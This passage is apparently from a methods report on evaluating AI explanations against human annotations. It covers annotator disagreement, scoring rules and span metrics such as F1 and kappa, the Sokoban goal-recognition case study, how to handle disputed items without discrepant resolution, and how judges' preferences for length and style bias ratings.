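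Some of the variety comes from the annotators rather than the items. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of her explanations, while another did so in 16% of hers on the same items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats these differences as lasting habits that a model can learn. Scoring systems against one annotator's answers would therefore favor those that share her habits.

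*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the same five annotators judged whether a statement followed from a photo caption, and later whether it followed from the photo itself. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. A change of reason was often sensible because the photo contained new evidence, but the labels alone would not have shown the change.

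When annotators of the captions split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.67 out of 6, compared with 5.39 when they were unanimous. Confident people can be wrong, but this is some evidence that the annotators who disagreed saw real support for different answers and weren't simply guessing.

How many answers to collect per item depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe three to five as common practice. They cite earlier work in which more than ten per item captured the range of responses well, even with a total of 1,000 answers or fewer. They also simulated how many ratings it takes to detect that one model is worse than another. On a set of toxic comments, comparing majority labels worked best with one rating per comment and as many comments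 as possible. On a set of conversations rated for safety, comparisons that used the whole spread of ratings worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. Few evaluators could collect that many explanations per item, but the trade-off is similar. More items help to estimate an average score against a single target, while finding out which answers people consider reasonable takes more answers per item.

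The simulations also show why it matters who gave which answer. Suppose five people annotate 20 items each. If one of them always marks long phrases, her habit affects 20 of the 100 answers. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for workers rating the toxic comments in batches, the number of ratings needed for the majority-label comparison rose from 500 to 2,500. Evaluators should therefore store each answer separately, with an anonymous code for the person who gave it.

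Three annotators is a sensible minimum. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that with two, a comparison can show only whether the model is closer to one person or the other, because there is no group view to compare it with. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that even with three, a two-to-one split may reflect a real difference of opinion or one person misreading the post.

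### Combining the answers

The usual way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose the task is to choose the most important move in a game, and three annotators choose moves A, A and B. The majority vote makes A the reference answer. A model that chose B gets zero, the same score as if it had chosen a move no annotator chose, even though one of the three annotators also chose B.

Other rules use the same three answers differently:

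| Scoring rule | Model chose A | Model chose B | Model chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of annotators matched | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Match with any annotator | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Majority voting is easy to explain, needs no training data, and stops one careless worker from deciding the reference. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simple voting beat more complicated statistical models when 10 to 20 fairly good annotators had labelled each item. Voting also suits evaluations that need a single target. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, distinguish such cases, where only what the annotators have in common matters, from studies meant to capture their different perspectives.

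The loss is greatest when the minority is right or has a good reason for its answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, adds that high agreement can result from removing the people or labels that differ. In the study of hints, agreement rose to 0.94 both with and without hints after the researchers filtered the annotations. Such a figure measures agreement in the remaining data and is little evidence of how hard people found the task.

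Evaluators usually combine annotators' highlights by a vote on each word. Brandl and Eberle keep the words that at least half of the annotators marked. The resulting reference can be a set of words that no annotator chose. If one annotator marks "tender" and "wise", another "wise" and "funny", and a third "tender" and "funny", every word gets two votes and the reference contains all three. If each annotator marks a single, different word, the reference is empty.

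Scoring an answer by the share of annotators it matches counts minority answers but gives them less weight. No answer can score 1 on an item that divided the annotators, so low scores may only mean that the items were hard. Accepting a match with any annotator treats every annotator's answer as valid. Rosenthal and colleagues took a similar approach, keeping up to three evidence sentences per question and preferring those that more annotators had marked. One of their questions, whether there was a year 0, shows why this can be reasonable. According to the passage, the usual calendar has no such year, which supports "no", but astronomers' numbering has one, which supports "yes". When a match with any annotator is enough, though, each extra annotator makes the test easier to pass, and a careless answer counts as much as a careful one.

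### Scoring one item

When annotators choose from a list, the score is the share of items on which the explanation matches the reference. Highlights can partly match the reference, so they need other formulas.

An invented ten-word review with a positive label reads, "A slow start but the last hour is deeply moving". The reference marks "last", "hour", "deeply" and "moving". The system's explanation marks "but", "deeply" and "moving". They share two words.

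- Precision is the share of the explanation's words that are in the reference: 2/3, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the explanation: 2/4, or 0.50.
- F1 combines the two, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.57. (Question-answering benchmarks apply the same formula to the words of an answer.)
- Intersection over union is the number of words in both, divided by the number in either: 2/5, or 0.40.

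An explanation loses precision when it marks too much and recall when it leaves something out. Recall is fair only if the annotators marked all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues warn that many highlights in ERASER contain enough evidence to justify the label, but not all of it. An explanation may therefore lose points for leaving out unnecessary words or for including good evidence that no annotator marked.

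Intersection over union is stricter than F1, but for a single item either can be calculated from the other. ERASER uses it to match whole phrases, counting a phrase in the explanation as a match if its intersection over union with a phrase in the reference is above 0.5. Phrases can therefore match despite small differences at their edges. In the invented review, "deeply moving" matches, "but" matches nothing, and the explanation misses "last hour", so precision, recall and F1 over phrases are all 0.5.

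None of these measures corrects for chance agreement. Suppose the explanation had marked all ten words. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.40, so its F1 would be 0.57 and its intersection over union 0.40. These are the same scores as before, so an explanation that doesn't distinguish between words would tie with one that makes a reasonable selection.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

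κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of words on which the explanation and the reference agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each had marked the same number of words at random. Agreement includes words that both left unmarked. In the original example, both mark two words and both leave five unmarked, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. The explanation marks 30% of the words and the reference 40%. By chance, both would mark a word 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.54. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.46, or 0.35. For the explanation that marks everything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.40 and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

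Brandl and Eberle choose kappa over F1 for this reason, but kappa depends on the length of the text. If the same seven marks appeared in a review of 100 words, F1 would still be 0.57, while kappa would rise from 0.35 to 0.56. This is because two people who each mark a few words in a long text are unlikely to pick the same ones by chance. Evaluators should be careful when comparing kappas from short reviews with kappas from long articles.

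Free text is harder to score. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of how language models generate explanations, describes automatic measures that compare an explanation's wording, meaning or structure with the reference. A correct explanation can therefore lose points if it is worded differently from the reference.

### How the instructions changed the ranking

Chiang and Lee used kappa to score five explanation methods against the highlights collected under each instruction. The methods explained BERT, a small language model from 2018. The most instructive comparison is between Gradient and Integrated Gradient. Gradient measures how sensitive the model's score for the correct label is to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation. Integrated Gradient adds up that sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one.

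Both methods give every word a number, so Chiang and Lee had to decide how many words to mark for each. They averaged the number of words the three annotators had marked, rounded down, and marked that many of each method's top words. They then calculated kappa against each annotator separately and kept the highest of the three values. A method therefore did well if its marked words resembled any one annotator's, and the annotators' answers had already set roughly the right number of words to mark.

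For the film reviews, the results were:

| Instruction | Share of words annotators marked | Gradient | Integrated Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the label | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
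| Examples with few words | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Examples with whole phrases | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Gradient scored about 0.42 whatever the instruction. Integrated Gradient scored higher than Gradient under the removal instruction (0.47) and lower after annotators saw examples with whole phrases (0.34). Which method looked better therefore depended on which of these two references an evaluator used.

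Integrated Gradient's score also tends to fall as the annotators mark more words. Perhaps its top few words are the obvious ones and the next few are not, so asking for more words lowers the score. The differences are modest for 100 reviews, and some may be due to chance.

The reversal didn't carry over to the commonsense questions, so the instruction doesn't always decide which method wins. Gradient won under every instruction, scoring between 0.55 and 0.61, while Integrated Gradient scored between 0.29 and 0.36. The removal instruction again produced the shortest highlights, at 20% of the words, but this didn't help Integrated Gradient. Chiang and Lee suspect that the model was too weak on this task for the methods to explain it well. It got 48.5% of the questions right, compared with 91.2% of the reviews. Since the methods explained the score of the correct answer, about half of the explanations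 were also about an answer the model hadn't given.

### Comparing the system with a human

A kappa of 0.42 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. Omar and colleagues point out that individual annotators also disagree with the majority vote, so even a human would not get a perfect score, and how close one could come depends on the task. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark the evidence for and against claims about climate change, which was difficult because the claims were often vague. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36. A system that reached 0.36 against one of these annotators would match that person about as well as the other two did, but the same score would be poor on an easy task.

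An evaluator can find the human level by holding out each annotator in turn and scoring both that person's answer and the system's against the remaining annotators' answers, as *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes. When annotators make one choice per item, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer.

For the answers A, A and B, each annotator who chose A scores 0.5 when held out, because one of the other two also chose A. The annotator who chose B scores 0, because both of the others chose A. The human average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.33. A model that chose B gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0 against the same pairs, which also averages 0.33. It did as well as the average annotator on this item, although it scored zero under the majority vote. A model that chose A gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.67, which is better than the human average.

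The group an annotator is compared with should not include her own answer. For some of the datasets in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included her own vote. If three annotators answer A, A and B, that method gives a human level of 0.67 instead of 0.33, because two of the three voted for the majority answer they are compared with. A system has no vote, so the comparison would make it look worse than it is.

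Holding people out works less well when each person has answered only a few items. In the *STATe-of-Thoughts* study, each of the 288 annotators judged only ten pairs, too few to test reliably against any one person, so the researchers pooled the comparisons. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for such data. It draws several human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and checks whether agreement across the group falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough. With the standard prompt, language models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Omar and colleagues tested models as annotators, but an evaluator could substitute a system's explanation for the model's answer.

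### What a single reference cannot score

A human comparison level makes a score easier to interpret, but it doesn't give credit for good answers that the reference lacks, and there can be many of these. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) examined 100 questions about patients' records and found at least one additional valid interpretation for 87 of them, with an average of 3.18 valid interpretations per question. Scoring against a single answer substantially underestimated how well the models did. These were requests for information rather than explanations, but "what best supports this decision?" is at least as open to interpretation as a question about a patient's record.

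In the simplest case, which Wiegreffe and Marasović warn about, the reference gives one of two equally good answers, and an explanation that gives the other scores zero.

Redundant causes are harder to deal with. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has missed two payments *or* earns less than £20,000, and both apply to one applicant. Either fact is enough to explain the refusal. If the reference includes only the missed payments, an explanation that cites only the low income scores zero on every measure above except kappa, which may be negative.

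Marking both facts in the reference doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single set of marks doesn't record whether the marked items work together or are substitutes for each other. An explanation that cites only the income now has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If the bank refused only people who had missed two payments *and* had a low income, the same explanation would leave out something essential but still get 0.67.

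The removal instruction works especially poorly here. Under the "or" rule, removing only the missed payments leaves the refusal just as certain, and so does removing only the low income. An annotator who followed the instruction literally would mark neither. The same can happen with a film review that calls the film a masterpiece and then one of the best of the year. Chiang and Lee required at least one mark, so a worker in this position had to disregard the instruction or choose arbitrarily. Some highlights under this instruction may therefore be short because people left out repeated evidence.

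A better reference lists each acceptable answer separately. For the "or" rule, the list contains "missed payments", "low income", and the two together. The score is the best match with any answer on the list, so citing low income alone gets 1. For the "and" rule, the list contains only the combined answer, so citing low income alone gets 0.67. To build the list, the evaluator can ask annotators whether anything else would have been enough by itself, or start from the different answers they have already given. Those answers need checking before they go on the list, because an annotator who disagreed may have misread the item.

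## Investigating disagreement between the model and its annotators

When an explanation differs from the reference, either could be wrong, or both could be acceptable. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often the reference is wrong in a simpler task, naming the object in a photograph. People have rechecked the labels of 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a widely used collection, and found that 11.1% were wrong. The label was wrong for 28% of the images where one older classifier disagreed with it, and for 61% of those where 66 classifiers all did.

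These figures don't apply directly to explanations, but they are a good reason to investigate disagreements before treating them as the model's mistakes. The XGR researchers investigated theirs and published enough detail for others to check their diagnosis.

### The Sokoban annotation study

Alshehri and colleagues recruited three graduate students, aged 29 to 40, from their university as annotators. The students didn't need to know Sokoban, the game used in the study. In a session of about an hour, each completed a training scenario and then watched clips of 15 unfinished games, five from each of three versions of Sokoban. The player has one box to deliver in the first version and two in the others, and can push both boxes at once only in the third.

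After each clip, the annotators answered the "why" and "why not" questions quoted earlier, marking one or two moves for each. They also proposed a move the player would have made if pursuing an alternative goal.

The researchers combined the three annotators' answers by majority vote. *Explainable Goal Recognition*, the 2023 paper on the study, reports no disagreements among the annotators, but according to the longer paper on the same study, an extra annotator typically resolved them. Three people are very unlikely to have marked identical moves for all 30 questions, so the 2023 statement may mean only that there was always a majority. This matters because a unanimous reference would be much harder to dismiss than a two-to-one vote.

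The researchers scored the model using its own ranking of the moves for each question, in which the model's answer has rank 1. The error is how many places the annotators' move ranks below the model's answer, divided by the number of moves in the clip. An error of 0 means full agreement.

The model fully agreed with the reference on "why" in 11 of the 15 scenarios (73%) and on "why not" in 14 (93%). With so few scenarios, these percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson method, calculated here from the published counts) run from about 48 to 89% for "why" and about 70 to 99% for "why not". They assume that the 15 scenarios are a random sample of the situations of interest, but the researchers designed them to vary in complexity.

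In 11 scenarios, the model fully agreed with the reference on the move the player would have made instead. In the other four, agreement was between 33% and 67%, presumably because those scenarios had several alternative goals. The 2023 paper and the 2024 text of the longer one both report an average of 89.4% for this measure, but the 15 values they list average 85.5%. Both also report a standard deviation of 0.65 for the "why" errors, which is impossible because every error lies between 0 and 0.50. The correct figure is a little under 0.2. The average errors, 0.10 for "why" and 0.008 for "why not", are correct, and the mistakes don't affect the counts of full agreement.

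The mismatches on "why" and on the alternative move fell in different scenarios, so the model fully agreed with the reference on all three tasks in only 7 of the 15.

### Game 3, scenario 5

Alshehri and colleagues examine one mismatch closely. The player can push both boxes at once, and the model predicts that they are going to *g*₁ and *g*₂. The alternatives are *g*₃ and *g*₄, or *g*₅ and *g*₆. To push both boxes to the predicted spots, the player has to stand to their right. For either alternative, the player has to stand to their left. The clip shows eight moves, which the model ranked as follows:

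| Move | Model's rank for "why" | Model's rank for "why not" | Annotators' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | "why" and "why not" |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | "why" |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | |

The model and the annotators both answered "why not" with move 2, which took the player away from both alternatives. They disagreed on "why", which the model answered with move 8 and the annotators with moves 2 and 7. The researchers interpret move 8 as the player getting into position to the right of the boxes.

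The published error for "why" is 0.44. Move 2 is six ranks from the top and move 7 is one rank from it, so their average distance is 3.5. Dividing that by eight moves gives 0.44. If the researchers calculated the error this way, annotators who marked two moves could fully agree with the model only if it had tied those moves for first place.

### Confusion, preference or a different definition

Alshehri and colleagues attribute the mismatch to "some confusion and/or preference" between the two questions. They point out that the annotators also gave the same answer to "why" and "why not" in other scenarios where they disagreed with the model.

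That pattern is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems. The model answers "why" with the move that has the highest value and "why not" with the move that has the lowest, so it gives different moves whenever the values differ. Annotators who mark one move for both questions will therefore disagree with the model at least once, however well they understand the questions. Marking one move for both can also be sensible, as in the grid example. In scenario 5, move 2 distinguishes the predicted goal from both alternatives, so it is a reasonable answer to either question.

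The annotators also marked move 7 for "why" but not for "why not", so they didn't treat the questions as identical. They could still have been confused. A quick way to check would have been to ask them to restate each question in their own words.

Another possibility is that the annotators understood the question and would have accepted that move 8 was stronger evidence, but liked an explanation that pointed to an early turning point. If so, they should still have preferred their own answer when they saw it beside the model's. They did not, although the follow-up was a weak test of this.

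The remaining diagnosis is that the annotators and the model defined importance differently. The model's ranks for "why" count backwards from the last move, except for move 1, which has no rank. A cumulative definition of importance produces this order if the total keeps rising. The error for "why" in this clip therefore measures little more than how early the annotators' chosen moves came. An annotator looking for the move that added the most evidence could well choose move 2, which has the worst possible rank.

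This diagnosis fits the published data best, but the ranks alone can't confirm it because they don't show how much each move added. Someone with the model's probabilities could calculate that by subtraction. If move 2 added the most, the model's assessment of the game matches the annotators', and only the meaning of "important" differs. If move 8 added the most, confusion and preference become more likely.

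### The follow-up

The researchers went back to the three annotators with the scenarios on which the annotators and the model had disagreed. They presented the model's answers and the reference as explanations from two different systems, and asked which was better. All three preferred the model's.

This is a reason to doubt the reference for those scenarios, since the people who produced it no longer favoured it. It is much weaker evidence that the model's explanations are better. If each annotator had chosen by flipping a coin, all three would have favoured the model one time in eight. Each may have judged several scenarios, but one person's choices are not independent, because someone who likes explanations that cite the latest move will probably choose them every time.

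The judges were the same annotators whose answers were in dispute. Being asked about an answer again may suggest that something is wrong with it, and students at the researchers' university may have guessed which system the researchers had built. According to the 2023 paper, the model's explanation was the first system and the reference the second, so any tendency to choose the first would have helped the model. Annotators were also asked which system was better, so those who found both explanations good had no obvious way to say so.

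Each system answered "why" and "why not" together. When the reference gave the same move for both, the model's pair of answers contained more information, so an annotator could have preferred it without thinking the model had answered "why" better.

Finally, the researchers reopened only the disputed scenarios. The annotators might have changed their minds just as readily about some answers that matched the model's.

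### A procedure for disputed items

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by following the steps below in order. The early steps take little effort and are sometimes enough on their own.

1. Confirm that the annotators and the model explained the same output. Replay the clip, and check the predicted goal and the numbering of the moves. Slips do happen. The published results for game 1 list two scenarios numbered 5 and none numbered 4.

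2. Confirm that they answered the same question, with the same foil. Compare the wording that the annotators saw with the formula that produced the model's answer. In scenario 5, this means calculating what each move added before contacting any annotators.

3. Look for equivalent answers. Two moves may have almost the same weight, or one may only complete what the other began. For the question about what the player would have done instead, list the first step of every shortest route. The planner returns one route, and an annotator who imagined another of the same length would appear to disagree. This could account for some of the low scores on that question.

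4. Ask the annotators for their reasons, without telling them what the model answered. "It moved away from the left-hand side" and "I thought you wanted the first useful move" call for different corrections.

5. Have new judges compare the two explanations. Remove any sign of where each came from, put them in the same format and randomise their order. Let judges answer "both" or "neither". If they choose "both", the evaluator can add the second answer to the list of acceptable ones, and if they choose "neither", the item needs a new reference.

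If the panel still had only three judges, they could all favour the model by chance. Six judges flipping coins would all favour it only one time in 64.

Judges who compare explanations on their merits may accept answers that overlap little with human annotations. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked passages that language models had marked as errors or propaganda techniques, without knowing which model had marked each one. They judged about half of the marks correct, yet the correct ones had only 24% overlap with human annotations, or 51% on a looser measure. They also judged a sample of 108 human annotations by the same method, and concluded that the quality of crowd workers' annotations varied even after a qualification test.

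### Separating errors from valid variation

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-developed method for the fourth step. The researchers built VariErrNLI, the dataset mentioned earlier, to distinguish annotators' mistakes from valid differences of interpretation. Four annotators (three computational linguistics students and one of the researchers) judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The 500 sentence pairs came from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed.

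In the first round, the annotators chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

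In one item, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and four annotators judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text leaves this open, because it mentions only how low the price can be. In the second round, all four accepted both of their explanations. The third annotator had answered that it follows, but later everyone, including that annotator, rejected the explanation for this answer. The fourth had answered that the text contradicts the $5 price. She later changed her mind, but two of the others found her original explanation reasonable.

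Her answer is an error under the researchers' definition, but they would have kept it if the other annotators had decided. The choice of who decides affects many items. Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations in the second round, while a majority of the other annotators accepted 83%. Chance-corrected agreement on the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed what annotators had rejected in their own work, and to 0.69 when they instead removed what the other annotators had rejected.

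Some of that rise is automatic, since the answers left after discarding unpopular ones are more alike. The remaining variation is more informative. After annotators had withdrawn their mistakes, the average item still had 1.5 valid labels, compared with 1.76 at the start.

Later work shows why an evaluator shouldn't rely on one person's verdict in the second round. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the VariErr data with a statistical model that separates item difficulty from annotators' habits. Under this model, a typical judge accepts a typical explanation about 90% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's explanations more readily than their general strictness would predict.

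Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreements look more like stable differences between people than noise around a single right answer. But the items varied in difficulty nearly as much as the judges varied in strictness, and four judges are too few to measure strictness precisely. It seems safer to attribute the disagreements to a mixture of hard items and stable differences between judges.

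Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to save labour by having language models write and check the explanations. The models, which were small or old by current standards, produced explanations supporting almost every possible label. The researchers then used the models' scores to rank labels from most to least likely to be an error. On a measure where a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 15, the best set-up scored 27. Ranking labels by how few of the other annotators had accepted them scored 46.5 in the original study.

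Zuo and colleagues also raised a doubt about the human method. They trained two small language models on the VariErr labels to predict how 100 crowd workers would split over other sentence pairs. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn made the predictions worse. Many other people might have chosen some of those labels. Or perhaps four annotators already understated the variety among 100 people, and removing any of their labels, right or wrong, reduced it further. Either way, recording withdrawn labels is safer than deleting them.

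The method would need only small changes for scenario 5. The annotators would write a sentence for each move they marked. A month later, they would see moves 2, 7 and 8, each with a reason, and say separately whether each answered "why". XGR supplies a move without a reason, so someone would have to write one in the annotators' style, such as "the player is getting to the right of both boxes". If those who had marked move 2 now rejected it, the evaluator could treat it as an error. If they accepted both 2 and 8, the new judges would consider both for the list of acceptable answers.

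### Correcting only the model's losses

The researchers reported the original "why" score of 11 out of 15 (73%), even though their follow-up gave them a chance to raise it. If they had rewritten the reference wherever the annotators now preferred the model's answer, the score could have risen to 15 out of 15. The temptation to do this is common because the disputed items are the obvious ones to recheck.

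Rechecking only those items can raise the score but can never lower it. A disputed item either stays a disagreement or becomes an agreement, and an item on which everyone already agreed cannot become a disagreement. Even a worthless check would appear to improve the model:

| What happens to the reference | Score on "why" |
|---|---|
| No changes | 11/15 (73%) |
| A coin flip decides each of the four disputes | 13/15 on average (87%) |
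| All four disputes go to the model | 15/15 (100%) |
| All four go to the model, and judges overturn one of the 11 agreements | 14/15 (93%) |

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against it in its 2007 guidance on evaluating diagnostic tests. In the guidance's example, 220 people take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. The tests agree for 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect test then settles the nine disagreements and shows that the new test was right in eight of them. Correcting the older test's results in those eight cases raises the apparent agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%.

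Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed. The new test was right for 212 people, or 96.4%. The revised figure leaves out almost all of the new test's errors, even though every correction was accurate.

A model and its annotators can also make the same mistakes, which an investigation that starts from disagreements would miss. In Sokoban, for example, both might pick a move that looks decisive but leaves an equally short route to another goal.

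The remedy is to audit some of the agreements as well. The FDA says that unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy require both this and a trustworthy way to decide who is right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review, reports that methodologists generally advise against rechecking only the disagreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a statistical method for studies that also recheck a random sample of agreements.

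The Sokoban study has few enough agreements to check them all. Judges could compare each agreed move with another plausible move from the same clip. The evaluator should mix these comparisons with those from the disagreements, so that judges don't know which answers are disputed.

In a larger study, reviewing a sample of the agreements is enough. In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 items, the model agrees with the reference on 733. Judges review all 267 disagreements and accept the model's answer in 160, which alone would raise the score from 73.3% to 89.3%. They also review 100 randomly chosen agreements and reject 8, which suggests that about 59 of the 733 agreements are wrong. Subtracting those lowers the revised score to about 83.4%.

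If a sample includes disproportionately many items of one kind, the estimated error rate needs to be weighted. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which language models checked the task materials twice. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Two people then independently reviewed 90 of these without seeing the models' verdicts, and their review changed two verdicts. That is 2.2% of the sample, but the researchers had deliberately oversampled tasks with suspected defects. Adjusting for this gave an estimated error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 tasks. The figure doesn't include mistakes by the reviewers.

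The evaluator should report the original score alongside any revised one. A 2023 study of a test for joint infections, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, goes further: it describes its investigation of discrepancies but does not revise the performance figures. Guo recommends publishing both scores for image benchmarks. In one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the ImageNet photographs had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring these photographs with corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, although some of the top ten models shifted by as many as two places in the ranking.

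For XGR, the original result would remain 11 out of 15 on "why". The researchers could report the revised score beside it, along with how many agreements and disagreements the judges had reviewed and how many of each they had overturned.

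## Interpreting preferences and satisfaction ratings

The annotators in the Sokoban study by Alshehri and colleagues may have preferred the model's explanations to their own partly as a matter of taste. Taste can affect an evaluation when annotators write the reference, when judges compare finished explanations, and when users rate the help they received. It distorts the results differently in each case, so each needs its own control.

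### Causes that annotators favour

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, lists hypotheses about which explanations people like and cites supporting studies. One hypothesis is that people prefer explanations with a single, simple cause. Another is that they want disproportionately more evidence before accepting a complex explanation.

If annotators prefer certain kinds of explanation, the reference annotations will reflect those preferences. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of a short employment history, a modest income and a large debt, none of which would have been enough alone. Annotators who prefer single causes may all mark only the debt. An explanation that lists all three causes is the most complete, but it then loses precision, while a system that always names one cause scores well.

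Explanations from people and algorithms can also use different kinds of features. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) compared how people and explanation algorithms would change an image to give it another label. People changed meaningful features rather than scattered pixels, and their images looked more like typical examples of the other class. An algorithm that correctly finds the few pixels that would change the classifier's output will therefore score badly when compared with people's answers.

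To check whether a reference reflects this kind of habit, the evaluator can show annotators a list of candidate causes, including types that nobody volunteered, and ask whether each is a good answer to the question. The list should include some wrong causes, in case annotators accept everything. If they reject the wrong causes but accept the types that nobody volunteered, the reference is too narrow. The evaluator should also calculate the agreement score separately for each type of cause, since a system may be losing all its points on one type.

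### Judges, length and style

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, asked 216 people to rate explanations of film recommendations. The recommender found links between films, such as a shared genre, and a language model wrote the explanations. People gave the lowest ratings, averaging 3.12 out of 5, to the version in which the model was given the actual link and usually wrote a single sentence. They gave the highest ratings, averaging 3.63, to the version in which the model had no information about the viewer's history or the recommender and so made up the viewer's preferences. Across all versions, people agreed most with the statement that the explanation would help them notice wrong recommendations.

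Longer explanations got higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.46), and so did explanations that were harder to read. This doesn't prove that people like length itself, because the one-sentence explanations also differed in content. But *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

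If judges favor longer explanations, the wordier system has an advantage. To check for this, an evaluator can write a short and a long version of the same explanation and have judges compare them. If they tend to choose the long version, the evaluator should match the lengths of the systems' explanations before comparing the systems.

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known early study of judges' preferences. The researchers had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, explain the correct answers to 250 items per task. Three crowd workers then compared each explanation with the one in the dataset, written by another crowd worker. The datasets were e-SNLI and two sets of explanations for commonsense questions, CoS-E and ECQA.

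The researchers gave GPT-3 a few example explanations, which they first took from the datasets and later replaced with better ones they wrote themselves. Finally, they trained a second model on crowd workers' judgements of which explanations were acceptable and used it as a filter to choose among five GPT-3 explanations. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the percentage of judgements that favoured GPT-3's explanation and the second is the percentage that favoured the dataset's. The rest were ties.

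| Source of the examples | CoS-E | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 45 to 20 | 34 to 53 | 25 to 64 |
| The researchers | 79 to 7 | 46 to 45 | 41 to 50 |
| The researchers, with the filter | 94 to 3 | 70 to 20 | 43 to 50 |

Whether crowd workers preferred model-written explanations in this study depended on the dataset, though people often cite it as showing that they do. GPT-3's explanations easily beat those in CoS-E, where one explanation for a puzzle about apples reads "webmath is designed to help you solve". They never beat those in e-SNLI. The comparison with ECQA was slightly unfair to the dataset, because its explanations also cover why the other answer options are wrong, and the judges couldn't see those options. The CoS-E result matters for agreement scores because it shows that judges can prefer an explanation to the reference it is scored against.

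Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that an explanation's acceptability correlated most with its grammar (0.31), less with its support for the answer (0.22), and hardly at all with whether it added new information (0.05). A version of their filter trained on the explanations without the questions picked an explanation that all three judges accepted for 47% of the commonsense questions, compared with 60% for the full filter and 31% for random choice. More than half of the full filter's improvement over chance therefore came from the explanation's text alone. Some of that improvement is legitimate, since a reader can sometimes see that a sentence is false or garbled without knowing the question.

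Another control is to have some judges choose between explanations without seeing the question. If they pick the same winners as the judges who saw it, the preferences probably depended little on how well the explanations answered the question.

Later results are mixed. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), six annotators rated explanations of ten claims and found the model's more persuasive than those of human experts (4.12 against 3.67 out of 5) but about equally sound (3.67 against 3.63). Ten claims are too few for a firm conclusion. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) is more reassuring. It found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which explanation people chose, though completeness may partly reflect length.

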